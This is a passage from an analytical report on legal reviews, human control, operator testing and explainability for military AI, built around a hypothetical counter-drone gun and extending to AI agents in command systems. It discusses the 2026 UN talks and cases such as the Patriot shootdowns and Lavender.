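Most lawyers agree that a significant change calls for a new review, but they define "significant" differently. According to Kwik, Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and Australia does so after modifications to existing weapons. One legal commentator would require a new review when an upgrade changes combat performance. The 2023 version of America's Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a variant if changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what officials approved.

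The strict view is that every version of a learned model needs a review, because any change could alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. If the gun's team retrains the classifier every six weeks, the lawyers would have to do eight or nine reviews a year for this one weapon. The permissive view is that most updates change nothing of legal importance. Kwik thinks it is an overstatement to say that small adjustments to a network's weights invalidate a review, but agrees that it is unclear when many gradual changes add up to a new system.

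A sensible compromise is for the lawyers to state in the original review which changes would reopen it. For the gun, these could include a new type of target, wider operating conditions, a higher error rate for any protected category or the removal of a safeguard. An update that repairs the display would not reopen the review. The engineers may not recognise which changes matter in law, so they would still have to test every version and send the lawyers the results.

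A system can also need a new review even if its code has not changed. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later adapted it for targeting. They argue that such a change of function can take a system outside its original approval.

### Whether the law sets a maximum error rate

No treaty sets a limit on how often a weapon may hit the wrong target. Some lawyers might infer one from the ban on weapons that a force cannot reliably direct, since a weapon that is inaccurate enough is plainly unlawful. The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful could even imply a permitted error rate of zero.

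The opposing argument is that the law judges decisions by what was reasonable given the information available. Kwik stresses that the law tolerates some uncertainty, although a commander must know enough to make a reasoned choice and take feasible steps to learn more. A limit of zero would rule out human gunners as well as machines.

A single acceptable error rate is also hard to defend, because the risk depends on where the system is used. Suppose a classifier mistakes 1 in 1,000 crewed civilian aircraft for a drone, and nothing else can stop the system from firing. At a desert post that meets one such aircraft a year, the system would fire on one about once in a thousand years. At a base that meets 730 a year, it would do so about every 16 months. Only the commander of the desert post could plausibly call autonomous fire reasonable.

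The gun's limit of one wrongful decision in 7.3 million encounters is therefore evidence that a commander acted reasonably, but it cannot be a legal pass mark. The legal argument should also explain who bears the remaining errors and why the base could not feasibly reduce them further.

### Whether to measure the machine against people or the rule

Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare them with soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. If a machine makes fewer mistakes, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia's delegate made a similar argument at a meeting in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons have great advantages and could reduce harm under humanitarian law, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

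Critics answer that doing no worse than the average soldier is not the legal standard. In the ICRC's view, the people who plan and carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate this to a machine. Machine errors can also follow a different pattern from human errors. The gun might wrongly fire at 1 civilian aircraft in 1,000, compared with 1 in 500 for crews. But if all the gun's errors involve air ambulances and the commander knows this, its lower error rate does not justify leaving it on while ambulances are flying.

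The legal rule has to be applied before the system is compared with people, because a lower average error rate cannot justify an attack that the commander has reason to think unlawful. The comparison becomes relevant when a commander has two lawful ways of stopping a drone. The duty to take precautions then favours the one that endangers fewer civilians, which may well be the machine.

### Legal assessment through the life of a system

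A weapon review is based on what people know when they write it. Kwik argues that the rules mostly call for a new review when the system or its surroundings change, so they miss cases where only people's knowledge has changed. In one hypothetical case, autonomous drones kill several civilians in a month because a local clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, triggers a false identification. In another, a language model that recommends targets has learned to give hurried answers when officers write urgent requests. Both faults were present from the start, but careful testing had missed them.

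Kwik proposes an "iterative" assessment, in which legal approval is provisional. Lawyers continue the review after the force adopts the system, collect data from its use instead of waiting for complaints, and revise the approval quickly when they learn something new. After the drone incidents, for example, they could forbid the drones in regions where people wear the pattern. Belgian rules already include part of this process, since relevant new information leads to a re-evaluation.

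Because a formal review can take longer than a month, commanders also have to react on their own, so units must report to each other as well as to headquarters. Suppose ten bases use the gun and each meets 730 crewed aircraft a year. At the classifier's limit, together they should see one aircraft mistaken for a drone every 20 years. If three bases each report such a mistake in the same month, each commander may think it was bad luck, but anyone who sees all three reports will know that something is wrong.

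The commanders will not know the cause at first. In Kwik's view, a reasonable commander acts on the broadest plausible explanation until there is better evidence. If all three aircraft were blue helicopters, that could mean suspending the gun's autonomous fire whenever any helicopter may be in the area, not just a blue one. A commander could also return to selecting every target.

Kwik presents all this as best practice and does not claim that Article 36 requires reviews after adoption. The reviews would also be expensive. Researchers cited by Kwik found that American post-strike assessments are under-resourced and focus on whether the strike destroyed its target, often neglecting harm to civilians. A force that never looks for civilian casualties will not discover that its software is causing them. Checking for them is easier with the gun than with most weapons, because it stays in one place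 and can record its camera footage before every shot.

### Who answers for an error

In its statement *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomes wording in the draft UN text that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The principle has wide support, but it does not specify who should be held responsible for a particular mistake.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a violation. To convict a commander, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge. Kwik reasons that a commander who didn't know of a risk lacks the guilty mind required for conviction, even if the risk was technically knowable. Under the Rendulic Rule, courts also judge commanders by the information reasonably available at the time.

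This could reward ignorance, since a commander who never receives reports of errors is harder to blame than one who reads them. Kwik answers that commanders must take feasible steps to reduce uncertainty, and that continuing to use the system can be unreasonable once warnings arrive. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General warned of a future in which responsibility for errors becomes harder to establish.

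Good records can reduce this problem. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of the crew had reported that it was descending, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing. Without the recordings, investigators would have found it much harder to tell whether the system had malfunctioned or the crew had misread it. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

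The gun should therefore record its inputs, its classifier's output, the software version, the state of every safeguard and each action by the operator. The base also needs to record which warnings reached which officer, and when. If the gun shoots down an airliner because somebody had switched off the tower link, these records can show who knew the link was off and who allowed autonomous fire to continue.

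### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, gives a working definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) that would probably cover the gun in autonomous mode.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus. It contains elements of a possible agreement on prohibited weapons, human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. An earlier draft, from July, came close to describing the contents of a safety case. According to the ICRC, that draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for functions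 that are adequately predictable and reliable.

The final text may be weaker. In one United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In another, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations.

The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a UN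 resolution in October calling for negotiations.

Accounts of who blocked the stronger mandate differ somewhat. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of a proposal that about 100 states supported. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, describes Russia as the leader of the opposition. It reports that the United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty but sought a compromise, and that Britain, France and Germany were among those preferring a non-binding agreement. Since decisions require consensus, Russia's objection alone would have been enough to block it.

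For at least the next two years, a project team will have to work with existing law and national policy. The ICRC has proposed stricter rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. The rules would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, area and duration, and allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The gun would satisfy several of these limits, because it stands in a fixed place, fires only at drones and has a supervisor. But a civil airfield lies five kilometres away, and many of the drones the gun would shoot at are models that civilians also fly. Under the ICRC's rules, the base might have to close the surrounding airspace to civilian traffic before allowing autonomous fire, or have the operator select every target.

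## Showing that people can understand and control the system

Armed forces often answer doubts about a weapon by promising that a person will stay in control of it. In a safety case, this promise needs evidence like any other claim, so the team has to test it with real operators. For example, having the operator select every target protects people flying past the base only if the operator can tell a helicopter from a drone in the time available.

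### What British and American policies require

JSP 936 bases Ministry of Defence policy on "meaningful human control", which teams achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement" during a system's life. A person doesn't have to approve every shot, but for each agreed use the team must state where people are involved and who answers for the outcome, and must review this if the use changes. The team must also analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the machine in every mode. That analysis serves as evidence for the safety case and the legal review.

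The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is more specific about the controls, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or request the operator's input. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

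The British wording is stricter, because it concerns whether people actually control the system's operation and effects. Under the other policy, a designer could argue that a working stop button gives the operator an opportunity to exercise judgement, even if hardly anyone could press it in time. But neither policy specifies how many seconds an operator needs or what share of the machine's errors an operator must catch.

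The hypothetical counter-drone gun would probably not need the directive's senior review. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. Since supervision is a condition of the exemption, a team that relies on the exemption should be able to show that the supervision works.

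The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 points towards less direct control. The Pentagon has not released it, but NDTV carries a Bloomberg report that quotes from it. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in present systems, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing any.

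In spring 2026, Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that people, not AI, make lethal decisions (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Lyngaas also reports that the law holds commanders responsible but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

The difference between initiating and monitoring matters most when the operator does nothing. If a person has to start each attack, the gun doesn't fire while the operator is distracted, but it does if the machine starts attacks and the person can only stop them. If the operator overlooks one alert in ten, the first arrangement lets one drone in ten through, while the second lets one mistaken attack in ten go ahead without anybody checking it.

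Britain may be moving in the same direction. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. The Ministry of Defence still says publicly that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The contracts, with 26 companies, are for software that helps soldiers choose and strike targets faster. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) criticises the ministry for not recording civilian harm, which also leaves a gap in the evidence for human control.

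### Five conditions that a team can test

Nobody can directly measure whether control is "meaningful", so the gun's team breaks control down into five conditions. The operator needs the right information, an understanding of how the gun behaves, enough time to decide, the authority to refuse, and a reliable way to stop the gun.

| Condition | Test for the gun | Result that would count against the claim |
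|---|---|---|
| Information | Delay the tower's aircraft positions by five seconds | Operators do not notice that the positions are old |
| Understanding | Show operators 20 recorded situations and ask what the gun would do in each | They expect it to hold fire when it would shoot |
| Time | Measure the time from alert to decision with several objects on the screen | Too many decisions take longer than the time available |
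| Authority | Have a senior officer press for faster firing during an exercise | Operators doubt a target but let the gun fire |
| Means | Press the stop button at each stage of an engagement | The gun starts a new burst after the operator has pressed it |

The operator has control only while all five conditions hold. If each held in 95 of 100 engagements and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold in only about 77. Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another. For example, an operator with plenty of time but an old picture of the airspace can decide carefully but will be relying on where aircraft used to be.

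Authority is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any design document. An operator may have the formal right to stop the gun but expect a reprimand if a drone then gets through. The team can check how commanders responded during exercises when operators stopped engagements that turned out to be correct. If the commanders criticised them, other operators will have learned not to stop the gun.

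JSP 936 requires users to take part in testing, including after software updates and retraining. This is sensible because operators who have learned where version 3.2 of the classifier makes mistakes may trust version 3.3 in conditions where it is worse. The Ministry of Defence also considers it essential to train people on unusual cases that force them back to manual methods. But the standard process for fitting equipment to its users, which JSP 936 makes compulsory for military projects, does not specifically address AI.

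### How much time the operator has

Suppose the radar detects a new type of drone at 2,000 metres, approaching at 50 metres a second. The gun has to stop it before it comes within 500 metres. The gun is approved to fire autonomously only at drones flying at up to 40 metres a second, so the operator must select this one as a target.

The drone covers the 1,500 metres in 30 seconds. The machine takes 12 of those seconds: five to confirm the radar track, three to find the object with the camera and classify it, two to turn the barrel, and two to fire and for the shells to reach it. That leaves the operator 18 seconds, which is enough to look at the picture, check the tower's list of aircraft and decide.

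If ten drones arrive together and the machine can work on all ten at once, the operator has 1.8 seconds for each. A gun with one barrel cannot do this, so its operator has even less time. In 1.8 seconds, an operator can press a button but can hardly compare two sources of information.

Average decision times are a poor basis for planning. Suppose trained operators take four seconds on average, but one decision in 20 takes nine seconds or more. If the team allows nine seconds for each decision, one operator can handle two drones in the 18 seconds available. The safety case should then limit this mode to two drones at a time and state what the base will do about a third.

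The team could make the operator's task easier in three ways, each with a drawback. A radar that detects drones at 4,000 metres would add 40 seconds, but the operator would still have only 5.8 seconds for each of ten drones. Five operators could take two drones each if the base had that many trained people on duty. One operator could use the whole 18 seconds to approve all ten as a group, but might also approve a helicopter that the software had wrongly included.

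The commander could also authorise autonomous fire in advance, when there is no hurry, but the team would need new evidence before allowing this against faster drones or more than eight objects.

Decision-support systems usually allow more time, but they can use it up by producing more recommendations. In an eight-hour shift, an officer has 24 minutes to check each target if there are 20, but under five minutes if there are 100. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may speed up targeting beyond people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A programme can prevent this by limiting how many recommendations each officer receives per hour, and it should base that limit on measured checking times.

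### Why an operator is not automatically an independent check

Engineers like to count the operator as a further safeguard because doing so greatly lowers the calculated risk. Suppose the classifier mistakes 1 crewed aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, and the team assumes that operators catch nine of every ten such mistakes. The team would then claim that the mistake goes uncaught for only 1 crewed aircraft in 10,000. If operators actually catch three in ten, it goes uncaught for 7 in 10,000, which is seven times the claimed risk.

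The same operators can catch most of a classifier's mistakes in testing and far fewer in use. Suppose they catch nine in ten in good light but only one in ten when the aircraft is in front of a low sun, because they see the same dark shape through the same camera as the classifier and are likely to misread it too. If testers work mostly around midday, they will measure a catch rate close to nine in ten. But if three-quarters of the classifier's mistakes in use happen in a low sun, the operators will catch only three in ten overall.

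A second source of information would make the operator more independent of the AI. When AI advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence recommends that the team identify the operator's other sources and where they come from, to learn how much the AI influences the decision. For the gun, the tower's aircraft list is a real second source, unlike a larger view of the same camera picture.

Automation bias weakens the check further. If the screen already shows the word "drone", the operator may look for signs that the label is right instead of asking what the object is. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes harm from this tendency ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Experience does not fully prevent it, since wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately.

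Better software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more errors of this kind when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the gun's classifier just meets the limit of one mistake in 146,000 encounters with crewed aircraft, and the base has 730 encounters a year, operators will see such a mistake about once in 200 years, so nobody on duty will expect one.

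The team therefore has to plant mistakes in exercises to measure how many the operators catch. By the zero-failure rule, 29 planted mistakes without a miss would support a catch rate of at least nine in ten. If operators caught 27 of 30, the true rate could be as low as 76 per cent. The team must also spread the mistakes over different operators, times of day and kinds of aircraft, because 29 catches by one operator, all involving helicopters at noon, would be little evidence of how the rest of the crew performs.

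Planting many mistakes in one session will make the operators more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary night, which inflates the catch rate. Planting a few over several months would be more realistic but take longer. A team that can't do this should use a low catch rate in its calculations or leave the operator out of them.

The safety case for the gun's autonomous mode should probably not count on the operator to stop mistakes. Suppose operators stop 12 of 40 planted mistakes within the four seconds they have in that mode. That is 30%, and the true rate could be slightly below 20%. The stop button is still worth having, but the classifier, the transponder check and the fixed limits must meet the safety limit without it.

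### Experiments with military participants

Researchers have only recently begun to test how military personnel respond to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then gave them advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. About half the advice was deliberately wrong.

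In the easier trials, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is reasonable, but it means an exaggerated account of the testing could mislead a crew.

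Kahn and colleagues also report widespread algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. They count 229 cases among cadets in 516 trials. The advice was right in only about half of those trials, so cadets would have rejected nearly nine of every ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrusted the AI.

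The result on automation bias is more convincing, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar, so they can't tell whether training made the difference. The result also doesn't show that the gun's operators would catch about 92 per cent of its mistakes. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the gun's operator sees the label straight away. The cadets also met wrong advice in every session, while an operator may never meet it in a whole career.

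An Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, came closer to a real display. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed each of 81 officer cadets 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long. The cadets played a gunner covering a patrol and clicked a mouse to shoot if a stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none.

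The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' decisions. The cadets seem to have trusted what they saw for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the research, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The experiment was also small. If a third of its 972 decisions fell under each type of label and cadets were wrong 10 per cent of the time without labels, a rise to 14 per cent could easily have gone undetected.

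The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare*, found that participants trusted software too little. It tested a replica of a military targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from software. The gap was largest when the strike would harm many civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much.

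Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. It compared two sources of information, so it shows whether people trusted software less than colleagues, but not how many wrong recommendations they would catch. People who know researchers are watching may also take more care than an officer with 80 more targets to check before morning.

Studies outside the armed forces suggest that motivation affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Soldiers deciding whether to kill somebody have a strong reason to be careful, but an operator near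 the end of a quiet two-hour shift may behave more like the online workers.

Together, the experiments are evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply obey the machine. But the gun's team can't use a catch rate from them in its safety case, because trust evidently depends on the display, the stakes and how sure people are of their own judgement. The team has to measure the catch rate with its own operators and equipment.

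### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents in the Iraq war show how a crew can have the power to stop a weapon without really controlling it. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

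A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than identifying false alarms.

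The crew had about a minute to decide, 15 times as long as the gun's supervisor has, but time alone was not enough. They lacked information, because both the aircraft's reply and the link to other units were missing, and they did not understand how the software could be wrong. The crew would have passed a test that measured only their reaction times.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With so few real missiles, even a low rate of false alarms is dangerous, as it is for the gun. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

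More human involvement would not have prevented every such accident. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though the ship's system had the correct data, and Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. Teaching crews to distrust their equipment in response to the Patriot accidents could cause more accidents like this one. Crews need to know when the equipment is reliable.

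### Reports of 20-second checks in Gaza

The most disputed claims about human control concern Israel's targeting software in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, published by the magazines +972 and Local Call in April 2024, about Lavender, a system that identifies suspected fighters. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of armed groups. One described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong.

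Israel disputes this account. In June 2024, its military replied that Lavender is a database for organising and comparing intelligence, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to make them a lawful target. Gospel suggests buildings and other objects to attack, and the military said its rules require analysts to investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. It also denied that its tools select targets for attack by themselves.

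Other writers also disagree about what happened. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the first reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the outcome to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. War on the Rocks reports that Amnesty International and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the reported use of Lavender, which Israel denies.

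If the officers' figures were right, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, and human checks would have had to catch those errors. Checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A team of 20 could finish the ten-minute checks in about 39 eight-hour days. An army could find 20 analysts, so a 20-second check would be a choice about staff and speed more than a technical necessity.

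Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule that requires independent investigation doesn't show that every officer carried one out. Records of how long officers spent on each case, which evidence they opened and how many recommendations they rejected would help show whether they did, but no such records are known to be public. For example, if one recommendation in ten was wrong and officers rejected only one in 100, they must have missed most of the errors.

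Even careful checking of each target does not settle how many targets a force should strike. Shereshevsky considers the speed at which such software finds lawful targets a greater risk than automation bias, though this argument is theoretical and has no experiments behind it. The law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and in the past they often held back because they could find only so many. An officer who checks each target correctly still has no say over whether the force should strike 50 a day, so a commander has to make that decision separately.

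### Who needs an explanation

Explainability means that people can learn why a system produced an output. Different groups need this for different reasons, and the Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify these groups and work out what each must understand.

| Person | What they need to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gun operator, with seconds to decide | Whether to rely on the label now | The camera picture, the tower's aircraft list and a warning if a safeguard has failed |
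| Targeting officer, with minutes or hours | What supports this target and what counts against it | Original images and reports, with their dates |
| Commander | Where the system tends to fail, and how often | Test results for each set of conditions |
| Accident investigator | What caused this particular error | Recorded inputs and a copy of the exact software version |
| Lawyer | What people knew and could have checked | A record of what was on the screen and who saw it |

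The ministry accepts in JSP 936 that a neural network's individual decisions can be difficult or impossible to explain in terms that people understand. It considers a system's effectiveness and performance more important, so testing is critical. A team can still measure the overall risk and judge whether the benefits justify it, even if nobody can explain an individual output.

This is a good rule for the gun because its operator has no time to read an explanation, and a plausible reason for calling a shape a drone would not make the label more likely to be right. Trial results are much more useful to the commander in deciding whether to allow autonomous fire.

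The ministry's view is less satisfactory for software that proposes individual targets. A commander may know that 95 per cent of its recommendations are right, but the officer has to decide whether a particular house is among the other 5 per cent. The officer needs to see the evidence for that target, but doesn't need to know how the network works. In the Minab case, a dated satellite image of the school would have been far more useful than a list of the factors that most influenced the software. The American directive covers both needs by calling for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit.

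If secrecy or a supplier's commercial interests prevent a team from revealing everything, the ministry recommends finding another way to give people sufficient understanding. For example, an operator of the gun who lacks clearance to see the classifier's design could practise on recordings of the classifier's known mistakes.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation is useful if it helps people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. If officers review 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong, an explanation that only makes them more willing to accept all 200 is not enough, because it does not help them reject the 20 wrong ones.

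| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 140 of 180 | 8 of 20 | 152 of 200 |
| With explanations | 170 of 180 | 14 of 20 | 176 of 200 |

In this invented trial, explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 76 to 88 per cent, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 8 to 14. The overall figure alone would hide the result that matters most to civilians, so the team should report both kinds of error.

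The Israeli experiments provide encouraging but incomplete evidence. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced participants' aversion and led them to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky adds that, when given more detailed information, participants trusted software as much as human analysts. That is an improvement if the software deserves as much trust as the analysts, but it could lead to more wrong strikes if the software is wrong more often.

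The kind of explanation also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to examine the output critically and verify it for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An officer who sees "92 per cent confidence, based on heat, shape and movement" can read it easily but has nothing to check, and would have a reason to stop if the display also included "last confirmed on the ground seven years ago".

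Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, were more useful to engineers than to operators in late 2026. They can highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier's label. If those parts are the trees behind a helicopter rather than the helicopter, engineers have found a fault that may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. They can confirm it by replacing the trees with sky and checking whether the label changes.

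Researchers can turn some of a language model's internal activity into readable text, but the text may be incomplete or wrong. No tool can yet fully and reliably explain why a large model gave a particular answer, and the model's own written explanation may leave out what influenced it. A safety case can use these tools to look for faults, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are none.

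### Recording what people saw and did

The gun already has to record its inputs, its outputs and the operator's actions. To show that the operator had control, the record must also include what was on the screen at each moment and what the operator did in response. Without this, an investigator might know that an aircraft's position reached the gun's computer but not whether the screen showed it to the operator.

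The team should also keep a working copy of every software version it fields. An investigator can then run the recorded picture through the same version of the classifier and change one thing at a time, such as the brightness or the background. This may show what caused a mistake even if nobody can explain the network's calculations.

For a targeting aid, the log should record which images and reports the officer opened, how long the check took and why the officer accepted or rejected the recommendation. These records can mislead, because an officer who leaves a file open during a phone call appears to have studied it, and one who knows that supervisors count rejections may reject a few at random. How officers respond to planted mistakes is better evidence, because the testers know the right answer.

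The logs are still useful for noticing change. Suppose officers spent nine minutes on a typical recommendation during trials and rejected 8 per cent, but after a month of war they spend one minute and reject 1 per cent. The software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. Until somebody finds out which, the commander should cut the number of recommendations, and the safety case should no longer rely on the officers as a safeguard.

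## Cases for language models and AI agents in command systems

The methods that suit the gun's classifier support much weaker claims about a language model at headquarters, because nobody can write down in advance everything the model might do. The classifier has one job, and testers can list every answer it may give. A language model might summarise a report and then draft a plan of attack, and if it runs as an AI agent, it also chooses its own steps.

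### Agents ahead of the test rules

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, until test procedures for them mature. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed no amendment to the manual in July 2026, and no later amendment is known. The Pentagon told GAO in March that it planned to revise its general policies on weapon testing, but the recommendation it was responding to did not concern generative AI.

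In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. The department promises rigorous testing and says that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, but the announcement gives no test criteria. Commanders can reject bad options, but this is only a partial safeguard because the agents may leave out better ones.

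Testers can still evaluate Agent Network, but the manual gives them no procedure for it. They may get one under a December 2025 law, described in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), that requires a Pentagon team to develop a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. Courtney also notes that each armed service decides for itself how much evidence an assurance case needs, so one service's approval does not formally count in another.

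In April an official said that users had built 100,000 agents on the Pentagon's AI portal in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Most of these agents probably do office work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence security official who called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge. Nobody could write 100,000 safety cases, so a force has to decide which agents need one. The rule for drawing the gun's boundary would work here too, so an agent would belong in a safety case if its error could lead to a wrongful attack and nothing else would catch the error.

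### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how far existing test methods can support a safety case. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

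| What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | An agent combines tools and steps in ways that nobody listed |
| They know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and further agents can join after approval |
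| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so identical starts can produce different plans |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent sets intermediate goals and changes priorities |
| Components behave predictably once combined | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified in advance |
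| An operator can supervise the system | The agents may work too fast and too opaquely for one person to follow |

In their view, the weak part of the case is the argument. A test report may accurately describe the agent on the day of the test, yet give little evidence of how it will behave after three weeks at a headquarters, with new tools and a full memory.

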